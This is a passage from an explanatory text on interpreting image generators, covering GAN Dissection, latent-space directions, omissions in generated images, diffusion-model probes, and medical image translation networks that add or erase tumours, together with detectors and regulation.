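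The network also has few things to represent. Boxes and players move in four directions, and each move affects only neighbouring squares. With 96 channels, the network can give many of these moves their own channels, so superposition is less of an obstacle than in an image classifier. A push has the same effect anywhere on the board, which suits filters that apply the same weights everywhere.

Researchers also had exact labels for the plan, because it consists of the network's own future moves. They could let the network play on and check whether a channel had predicted those moves correctly. Hydrologists had to compare memory cells with another model's estimates of soil water and snow. With Sepsis Watch, even the diagnosis is often disputed, and the treatment that follows a warning changes the patient's outcome.

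Finally, Sokoban has complete rules and can be rerun freely. The researchers could build a level with exactly two routes, block one, and run the same moment again with a single channel changed. They could also invent a patient for a sepsis network, but they would have no rules for how that patient's condition should develop over the next four hours.

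## GAN Dissection: finding objects inside an image generator

The researchers who explained the Sokoban network could compare its internal plan with the moves it later made, but an image generator doesn't allow this comparison. A GAN trained on photographs of churches takes a latent vector of, say, 512 random numbers and outputs a picture of a church that doesn't exist. No correct picture corresponds to those numbers, so the output can't be wrong in the way a diagnosis or flood forecast can.

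Attribution is also of little use here. It might show that the 212th number contributed most to the steeple, but that number was chosen at random and doesn't stand for anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, tried something similar on a GAN that makes small pictures of clothes from 100 random numbers. They changed one number at a time and used a separate classifier to measure how the probability of each kind of item changed. Only a few numbers had a strong effect on any one kind. This shows which numbers to change to get a bag, but the category "bag" came from the classifier, and the results don't explain how the GAN turns the numbers into a picture.

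The discriminator makes the generator harder to interpret. Training never compares a generated picture with a particular photograph. The generator learns only through the discriminator's corrections, so the standard of realism it was trained to meet exists only in the weights of a second opaque network, which developers usually discard after training. Keeping the discriminator might not help much, since in theory an ideal one ends up giving every image the same score. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied the generator because it must represent everything needed to produce the images, while the discriminator only has to capture how real and generated images differ.

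### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, whose convolutional layers build an image from a 4 × 4 grid up to 256 × 256 pixels. Each generator was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms, without labels for the objects in them. The researchers asked whether a generator that produces images of trees has units for trees, or produces the right pixels in a way unrelated to the human concept of a tree.

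A unit here means a whole channel, as in the studies of InceptionV1. Bau and colleagues generated an image, enlarged one unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, and marked the pixels where the activation exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network, which other researchers had trained to label every pixel of a photograph, marked the pixels that showed a given object. Bau's team scored the match between the two maps by intersection over union (IoU), as in the comparison of heat maps with radiologists' outlines.

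If a unit is active on 100 pixels and a tree covers 80, with 60 pixels in common, together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels. The score is 60/120, or 0.5. Bau and colleagues added up the pixels over 1,000 images before dividing, so a close match in a single image could not give a unit a high score. They then named each unit after the object it matched best.

Real scores were well below 0.5. One of the best units, in a dining-room generator, matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and a living-room unit matched sofas with 0.29. The tables varied in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, which suggests that the unit stood for something more general than a particular pattern of pixels. To count as a match, a unit needed only an IoU of 0.05 and a pixel accuracy of 75 per cent. In the tree example, nine shared pixels instead of 60 would have met the IoU requirement. A unit can therefore be called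 a "sofa unit" even if it matches sofas only loosely.

Units that matched objects were mainly in the middle layers of the generator. In a living-room model with 14 internal layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports the matches in layer 5 of a kitchen generator: 19 for whole objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material. In an image classifier examined for comparison, most object units were in the last convolutional layers. This makes sense because a classifier's final layers lead to a decision about the scene, while a generator's have to produce pixels.

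Many units often match the same object. In the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 matched sofas, and in the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units in layer 3 matched tables or parts of tables.

### Switching units off and on

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree might not cause the tree. To test this, Bau and colleagues set groups of units to zero and let the remaining layers finish the picture. They also did the reverse, setting the units to the average value they have where the object is present. The average causal effect is the difference between the two:

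effect = average object area with the units on − average object area with the units off

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try. GAN Dissection instead gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1, adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, with a penalty for turning many of them up, and kept the 20 units with the highest settings. Some experiments used the 20 units with the highest IoU instead.

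When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a generator of church images, the area of trees fell by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes details of the building that the tree then hides. They may be right, but the later layers could also have filled the gap from the surrounding activations and produced much the same picture. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to trees. Similarly, the activation of a window unit in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive.

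In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 units removed most people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that some objects are optional and others define the scene. Alternatively, chairs may just depend on more than 20 units, which is quite plausible given the 65 sofa units. If so, switching off more units might have removed them.

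Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at one position at a time in the 8 × 8 grid of a church generator's layer 4. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, and its size, angle and style suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The researchers followed the change through later layers and found that it kept growing until layer 12 but had much less effect near trees and sky than near buildings. They had found units that can produce a door, but they say they don't know how the later layers cancel one in an implausible place.

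The most practical result concerned units that were most active in pictures with obvious visual errors. A person could pick out 20 of these units in about ten minutes by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. The table shows the effect of switching them off. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

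| | FID | Judged more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flawed units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The team selected these 10,000 images for high activations on the flawed units, so the typical improvement would be smaller. Still, people found the responsible units and repaired part of a network without retraining it, and the random control rules out the possibility that any small ablation helps. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a later summary, gives different scores, with the FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11, but nearly the same relative improvement.

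### Only what the segmentation network can name

All the object names in these results come from the segmentation network, which is also a black box and has a fixed vocabulary of 336 kinds of object, plus some parts and materials. A generator could have a unit that closely matches something outside this list, and the method would give it a poor label or none. The segmentation network also makes many mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that its average IoU was only 23.4 per cent for objects.

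To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe what each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these, and most human raters accepted 149 of the labels as accurate. The other 47 units were clear to people but received no confident label. One of them responded to the white bars above and below some pictures, which the segmentation network had no label for.

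People did not agree on a description for the other 311 units, about three fifths of the layer. These units may be polysemantic, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, or they may do something that has no everyday name.

In five cases, people rejected the automatic label. One unit looked like a sofa unit in the 20 images that activated it most, but over 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings. The people's judgement and the automatic label were based on different ranges of the unit's behaviour, so the disagreement doesn't simply mean that the people were right and the label was wrong.

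The segmentation network can also mislabel unrealistic images. It labeled parts of an older GAN's distorted bedrooms as sky, ground and buildings. The researchers removed many of these false labels by ignoring units associated with unrealistic images, but this means the method works best on generators that already produce realistic images.

### Directions that change one attribute

Other researchers studied the latent vector instead of the units. One of its 512 random numbers may mean nothing by itself, but a particular combination of all of them might correspond to age or a smile. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) looked for such combinations in a Progressive GAN that generates faces.

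They generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for age, gender, smile, eyeglasses and the direction the head was turned. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of latent vectors. The direction n at right angles to this boundary is the direction in which the attribute changes fastest. To edit a face, they replaced its latent vector z with

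z + αn

and a larger α made the face older, say, or turned the head further. The boundaries classified over 95 per cent of clear cases correctly and between 75 and 90 per cent of all faces. If the researchers moved a vector too far, the result no longer looked like the same person.

Moving along one direction often changed more than one attribute. Faces made older also tended to become more masculine and acquire glasses. Such directions are called entangled. Multiplying two directions number by number and adding the products gives the amount of entanglement, which is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. A step of 3 along the age direction therefore also moves a face 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 along the glasses direction, which is more than one standard deviation of the ordinary variation between faces.

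The likely cause is the training data. In the celebrity photographs the GAN learned from, older men wore glasses more often than other people, and the generated faces had a similar pattern. The GAN objective doesn't reward separating age from glasses, since a generator that reproduces the correlation is imitating the photographs correctly.

Simple geometry can remove the overlap. If n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the glasses direction, the corrected direction is

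n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

If each direction had only two numbers instead of 512, the glasses direction could be (1, 0) and the age direction (0.38, 0.92). Subtracting 0.38 × (1, 0) from the age direction leaves (0, 0.92), which still points mostly towards greater age but no longer towards glasses. In Shen and colleagues' examples, moving along the new direction made people older without adding glasses.

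*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, found that adding glasses to a face raised its age score a lot, while making the face older barely changed its glasses score. The overlap between two directions is a single number, so it can't represent this one-sided effect. Part of the asymmetry might come from the classifier, which was trained on similar celebrity photographs and may score faces with glasses as older.

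StyleGAN, a later design, first passes the latent vector z through a separate network that turns it into another list of numbers, w, and then feeds w to every layer. Directions for different attributes are almost at right angles in w, but the age direction sometimes included glasses anyway. The correction can't remove the glasses, because it subtracts almost nothing when the age and glasses directions are already almost at right angles.

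Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, got better results by working one step later in StyleGAN2, where each layer converts w into one number per channel that sets how strongly the channel varies. They scored how far each number was tied to only one attribute, with 1 as a perfect score. The original latent vector scored 0.31, w scored 0.54 and the channel numbers scored 0.75. In a face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channel numbers that act on the layers' activations consistently affected one region, most often clothes or hair. Different numbers controlled an ear's visibility, its shape and whether it had an earring.

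This makes StyleGAN2 easier to control than the earlier generators, but it is still not transparent. More than two thirds of the 6,048 numbers had no consistent local effect. Wu and colleagues also relied on a segmentation network to find the regions and 40 classifiers to define the attributes, so they had the same difficulty with anything those networks couldn't recognise.

### What a GAN leaves out

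In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for objects that image generators leave out. They ran the segmentation network on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and compared how much area each kind of object covered. A church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. A bedroom generator left out people, cushions, lamps and several kinds of furniture.

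They summed up the differences in one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

The first term compares the average area of each object in generated images (μ_g) and training images (μ_t). The second compares how much the areas vary and which objects tend to appear together. Two samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, a rough measure of the noise. StyleGAN scored 22.6, a Progressive GAN 85.2 and an older GAN 428.4. The newer designs omitted less, though even StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

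To see the omissions in individual pictures, the researchers took real photographs and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching over latent vectors failed because the generator had too many layers, so they searched over the activations of an early layer instead. This search is easier, and the later layers can make every image that the whole generator can make and others besides. If even this search can't reproduce a person, the whole generator presumably can't either. In the reconstructed images of churches, large human figures were missing rather than blurred or deformed, and the scene continued where they had been.

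The search recovered generated images almost perfectly, and Bau and colleagues cite this as evidence that its failures on photographs come from the generator's limits. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because generated images hardly ever contain large people, so the test is weak evidence of how well the search would recover one. The object counts also support their conclusion, and they don't depend on the search.

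Looking at individual pictures would not have revealed any of this, because a church without people in front of it is a normal photograph and the omission shows only in the collection as a whole. Suppose one real photograph in ten contains a person. A random set of 20 then has a 12 per cent chance of containing nobody, so 20 generated churches without people would hardly look suspicious. A viewer would have to think of counting people, and then count them over hundreds of images.

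The discriminator has much the same difficulty. Suppose a tenth of real photographs contain people, and a generator never produces such images but is otherwise perfect. Every other kind of image is then 1/0.9 times as common among generated images as among real ones. The best possible discriminator would output 1 / (1 + 1/0.9), or 0.47, for each generated image, compared with 0.50 if the imitation were perfect. It could identify photographs with people as real with certainty, but training corrects the generator only on images it generates, none of which contains a person.

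Real discriminators are weaker than the best possible one. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a proof by Arora and colleagues that a discriminator of realistic size cannot in general detect such omissions. Letting the discriminator compare images within a batch can help. Bau and colleagues found that the units of a Progressive GAN trained this way matched over 40 per cent more types of object, part and material than those of a GAN trained without it. This does not explain why the church generator left out people but kept rarer things such as fountains, which Bau and colleagues list as an open question. Omissions are dangerous when a GAN alters a medical scan.

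### From GANs to diffusion models

Researchers have carried GAN Dissection's questions over to diffusion models more successfully than its findings. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for omissions on four diffusion models. They generated images from the captions of real photographs, then compared the two sets using a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 learned concepts instead of a segmentation network with 336 objects. This meant nobody had to decide beforehand what might be missing. The models produced too few bird feeders, DVDs and blank areas on documents, and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds. These results still depend on another network, the image model whose activations the autoencoder had learned to describe, and the study treats the generators as black boxes.

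A diffusion model is harder to look inside than a GAN in one respect, because it runs the same network over many denoising steps. A unit may do one thing when the image is almost pure noise and another when only fine details are missing. *CASL* (2026) deals with this by giving its sparse autoencoder information about the current step. But most diffusion models take a written prompt as well as random noise, which makes interpretation easier because at least one of their inputs means something to the user.

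Researchers still use the two stages of GAN Dissection, matching a component to a concept and then testing it by intervention, but with autoencoder features instead of single units. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on image generators that combine diffusion with a transformer. Given a phrase such as "red dress", their method finds the image patches that activate each feature most strongly, picks the feature whose patches best fit the phrase, and adds that feature's direction to the activations inside the dress. In 1,000 test cases, a single feature achieved up to 86 per cent of the improvement of a comparison method that was given a finished image of the target. This is the most favourable figure, because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each case. In one example, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to red but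 nearly doubled the unwanted change to the rest of the picture.

Xu and colleagues stress that knowing what a feature responds to does not show that it can control the image, much as a tree unit's IoU did not show that it caused trees. They also trained their autoencoders on generators that need only one denoising step, which avoids much of the difficulty of having many steps. They evaluated the results using two other networks, one to outline the dress and one to score how well it matched the words, so the experiments also depend on what those black boxes can recognise.

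## Medical image translation: GANs that add or remove disease

In medical image translation, a GAN's omissions can harm patients, unlike the omission of people from generated church pictures. The input is a real patient's scan, and if the network leaves out a tumour, a doctor may miss it.

Image translation turns one kind of image into another that shows the same thing. Researchers have built networks that generate a CT scan from an MRI scan, a sharp scan from a coarse one, or a picture of stained tissue from a picture of unstained tissue. Accurate translation could spare patients a second scan or some radiation, and in pathology it could also save tissue. Pathologists normally colour thin slices of a biopsy with chemicals before examining them. Buntz (2026) points out in *Pictor Labs launches NVIDIA-powered on-prem AI staining at USCAP 2026* that each stain uses up tissue, so a small biopsy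 can run out before molecular testing begins. Virtual staining generates the coloured image without the chemicals.

### The CycleGAN losses

The most direct way to train a translator is with pairs of images that show the same tissue in both forms, but such pairs are often scarce. *PRINTER* (2025), a paper on virtual staining, explains that laboratories rarely stain a slice twice and that neighbouring slices are hard to align. The CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needs only two separate collections of images, one for each form, which can come from different patients. The audit of COVID-19 detectors used a CycleGAN to find out how two groups of X-rays differed.

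As in that audit, one generator, G, translates an image x into the second kind, and another, F, translates it back. Training again adds a penalty for round-trip errors to the two GAN losses. Zhu and colleagues multiply this penalty by a weight, λ, which they set to 10.

The discriminator that evaluates G's output doesn't receive x, so it can check whether G(x) looks like a typical member of the second collection, but not whether the image shows the right patient. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many translators would produce the same overall distribution of images, which is why they added the round-trip penalty.

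The penalty rules out many bad translators, but not all. Suppose half the brains in each collection have a tumour. G could add a tumour to every healthy brain and remove it from every sick one, and F could reverse the changes. Half the outputs would still show a tumour, and translating any image there and back would recover the original, so the total loss would be as low as for a perfect translator. F would need some trace of a removed tumour to restore it, but CycleGANs can hide such information in an image.

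### Why erasing a tumour can lower the loss

The two collections often contain different proportions of sick patients, and the losses then reward errors. Suppose half of the input scans show a tumour but only a fifth of the target scans do. For a faithful translator, the table gives the output of the best possible discriminator, calculated with the formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, and the resulting generator loss in the version developers usually use for training.

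| | Healthy | Tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target collection | 80% | 20% |
| Share of faithful translations | 50% | 50% |
| Best discriminator's output, D | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Generator's loss, −log D | 0.49 | 1.25 |

Erasing a tumour therefore lowers the generator's loss by more than 0.7. The round-trip penalty may not prevent this. If the tumour covers 2 per cent of the pixels and F fails to restore it, getting each of those pixels wrong by 0.5, the average error over the image is 0.01. Multiplying by λ gives a penalty of only 0.1.

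The advantage shrinks as tumours disappear from the output. With these numbers, it would fall to the size of the penalty once about 23 per cent of the translated images showed a tumour. By then, the network would have erased about 270 of every 500 tumours.

### Brain scans with 11 different shares of tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that real networks make this mistake. They translated brain MRI scans from one type, FLAIR, into another, T1, which has different contrast. Their data were 1,700 simulated slices, half with tumours, with the correct T1 image for every FLAIR image. They kept 300 slices for testing.

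They trained three kinds of network, the first of which was a CycleGAN. The second was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the original and the translation together and can therefore reject a realistic T1 image that doesn't match the FLAIR image. The third had no discriminator and minimised the average difference in brightness from the correct T1 image. They trained each kind 11 times, varying the share of T1 images showing tumours from 0 to 100 per cent, and used a separate classifier instead of a doctor to look for tumours in the results.

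The CycleGAN put more tumours into its translations of the same test images when the T1 training set contained more of them. It removed tumours from sick patients' scans after training only on healthy T1 images, and added them to healthy scans after training only on T1 images with tumours. The classifier's results varied less for the conditional GAN, but that network's pixel errors still changed with the share of tumours. The network without a discriminator was the least biased, and clearly failed only when its training data contained no tumours. It could translate healthy brains even after training only on sick ones, probably because most of a slice with a tumour is healthy tissue.

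The classifier was right only 80 per cent of the time, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But a fixed error rate wouldn't produce a steady rise with the training share. The classifier also missed some of the bias, since in some examples it gave the right answer for all 33 networks even though the tumour visibly shrank or grew.

The comparison put the CycleGAN at a disadvantage. Half of its FLAIR images showed disease throughout, while the share of T1 images showing disease changed. The other two networks trained on pairs, so both shares changed together. The CycleGAN's disadvantage is realistic, since unpaired collections often come from different groups of patients. Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, and few developers would collect only healthy scans on purpose. But a developer can balance the collections only for diseases that somebody has labelled. If a rare condition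 is missing from the target images, the network could remove it from translated scans in the same way, without anyone knowing it had been there.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret such images directly, but they did not object to using the images as extra training data for other networks.

### Why nobody notices

Training a generator against a discriminator makes the generator's errors look realistic. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists tried to tell GAN-made MRI images from real ones. They recognised only 19.3 per cent of the synthetic images and mistook 16.7 per cent of the real ones for synthetic, so they were essentially guessing.

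Comparing the translated image with the real one would reveal the error, but translation is meant to avoid the need for the real one. FDA researchers Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) write in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that without a reference image it may be impossible to identify all the false features. Older imaging faults, such as streaks around a metal implant, are easier to recognise because they don't look like anatomy.

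Checking the output against the input has limits too. Suppose each pixel of a coarse scan is the average of two finer ones. A value of 10 fits smooth tissue with values of 10 and 10, but also an edge with values of 5 and 15. A network that sharpens the scan could produce either pair, and both would match the measurement exactly. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) examines this problem for accelerated MRI, in which the scanner takes fewer measurements to save time. If a detail leaves no distinguishable trace in the measurements, comparing the output with them cannot reveal that a network has lost or invented it.

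Heat maps don't solve the problem either. If we use integrated gradients to explain the brightness of an invented tumour, the method has to divide all of that brightness among the pixels of the input scan, even though the tumour came from weights fitted to other patients' scans. The map might therefore highlight healthy tissue as if it were evidence for the tumour.

### Extra bowel loops and missing cells

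Researchers usually call plausible but false content a hallucination, though they disagree about what the word covers. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) counts only invented abnormalities, not erased lesions. Other researchers count both, so published rates are hard to compare.

Another FDA group trained a GAN to sharpen CT scans with a quarter of the normal resolution. In one image, the GAN turned a single loop of bowel into two and added a structure that looked like plaque. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such errors automatically. The method breaks small patches of the sharpened scan and the real one into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and measures how well the two agree at each level of detail. It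 flags a patch if agreement is poor at a level where the network should still have been accurate.

The method flagged 3.7 per cent of patches (about two of the 64 in each image) when the scans had the same smooth processing as the training data, and 6.5 per cent (about four) when they had a sharper kind. These are rough error rates, because a stricter threshold would flag more patches and the method visibly missed some errors. All the test images came from one patient, including the five that the researchers used to set the threshold. The rise on unfamiliar scans is more informative than either figure alone, because both tests used the same patient and threshold.

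*A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that needs no real stain for comparison. The GAN it checks turns an image of unstained tissue's faint natural glow into an imitation of the standard stain, which colours cell nuclei blue or purple and their surroundings pink. The detector translates this imitation back to the glow and forward again several times. Small errors accumulate over the rounds, and a convolutional network then evaluates the whole series of images.

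| | Kidney | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually stained test images | About 2,100 | About 2,400 |
| Patients they came from | 3 | 1 |
| Detector's accuracy | 99.8% | 97.8% |

Three pathologists also scored some of the images without seeing the real stain. The images on which they reached a consensus included 61 kidney images and 40 lung images from badly trained GANs. The detector rejected all of these, but the pathologists accepted some. Kidney images they accepted were missing several nuclei. In a separate example from a patient rejecting a transplanted lung, a bad GAN left out many of the immune cells that indicate transplant rejection. The stain looked good, and a pathologist could have concluded that there was no rejection.

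Huang and colleagues call the detector's performance superhuman, which is too generous. The pathologists were scoring the quality of the stain, which can look good even when cells are missing. More importantly, the researchers labelled images as hallucinated if they came from a GAN whose training had been stopped early, and as acceptable if they came from a well-trained one. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise the output of poorly trained GANs rather than false tissue. It also caught GANs that had failed because they were trained on too few images, which suggests that it learned something more general. But the test can't show whether it would notice one invented cell in an otherwise excellent image.

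A better test would use images whose errors are known exactly. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to plant realistic errors of a chosen type, place and severity in brain scans, and published 4,350 annotated images. Detectors that do well on planted errors may still miss the ones that translation models make.

### Remedies

Paired training data help most with the error that Cohen and colleagues found, because training directly penalises the network for every tumour it gets wrong. They don't help with a disease that is missing from the pairs, and even the least biased network failed in that case. They also can't supply information that the input lacks. PET scans show the activity of tissue and CT scans show its structure, so Granstedt and colleagues expect false content in any CT image calculated from PET and advise against trying. Dropping the discriminator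 altogether tends to blur fine texture, because a network that only minimises pixel error gets a lower average error from a blurred compromise than from a sharp guess.

Developers can also prevent a network from changing anything the scanner measured, but the network can still fill in what the scanner did not measure with false information. Adding noise during training makes networks more stable but somewhat less accurate. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that none of the existing methods prevents hallucinations.

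Uncertainty estimates can catch some errors. If repeated runs of one network, or runs of several networks, give different results, the region where they differ is suspect. Xia and colleagues distinguish such fluctuating errors from systematic ones, which can come from flawed training data. Ten CycleGANs trained on the same healthy T1 images might all erase the same tumour, so comparing their results would not reveal the error. Huang and colleagues estimate uncertainty differently, by translating an image repeatedly, and heat maps of their detector marked some missing tissue and noisy areas. But the detector is also a black box. Pathologists rejected an image full of red blood cells, while the detector accepted it because its training data contained few like it.

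The discriminator can also be useful after training. *Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images* uses it to screen out damaged or badly stained images before a GAN translates them. This protects the GAN from unsuitable input but doesn't check its output. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* checks the output using a segmentation network to outline blood vessels, muscle and fat before and after translation. Any change in the outlines suggests that the GAN added or removed anatomy, but this check covers only the tissues the segmentation network can identify.

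The most relevant check for patients is whether doctors reach the same diagnosis from synthetic images as from real ones. In *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, three radiologists read contrast-enhanced mammograms, which normally require an iodine injection, and synthetic versions made without one. Their average sensitivity fell from 87.4 per cent on the real images to 72.1 per cent on the synthetic ones, while specificity fell only from 92.3 to 90.0 per cent. Suspected lesions tended to look fainter in the synthetic images, so the loss was mostly in missed findings, which a reader who sees only the synthetic image cannot notice.

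Virtual stains have done better. *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* reports that diagnoses from virtual and chemical stains agreed in about 80 to 95 per cent of cases. Some of the disagreement is normal, because pathologists also disagree with one another and with their own earlier diagnoses. In *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining*, two pathologists graded precancerous changes of the cervix with 68.2 per cent accuracy from the standard stain and 74.6 per cent when they also had two virtual stains. Higher average accuracy is good evidence that a tool is useful, but it doesn't show that any particular virtual stain is correct. The results also apply only to the diagnoses tested, because a translator that preserves signs of one disease may erase those of another.

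### Clinical use

Software that improves existing scans has reached hospitals, though it doesn't necessarily use GANs. Xia and colleagues name two products with FDA clearance, SubtlePET and Precision DL. *MR-guided PET Enhancement Software Gets FDA Clearance* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA also cleared MICSI-PET, which uses a patient's MRI scan to enhance a PET scan of the brain. These products start from a scan of the kind the doctor wants, which is safer than calculating it from another kind of scan.

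In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for rigorous testing but, as Xia and colleagues point out, never mentions hallucinations. American rules also don't require radiology departments to monitor such software continuously. The American College of Radiology has started its own monitoring programme.

Virtual staining is further from routine diagnosis. Pictor Labs, a company that grew out of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Buntz in April 2026 that it offered its products for research only and was still evaluating how to seek approval. It reports that pathologists found its virtual stains visually comparable to chemical ones in 99 to 100 per cent of the regions they reviewed. For diagnostic use, it would also need to show that the same cells are present in the virtual and chemical stains.
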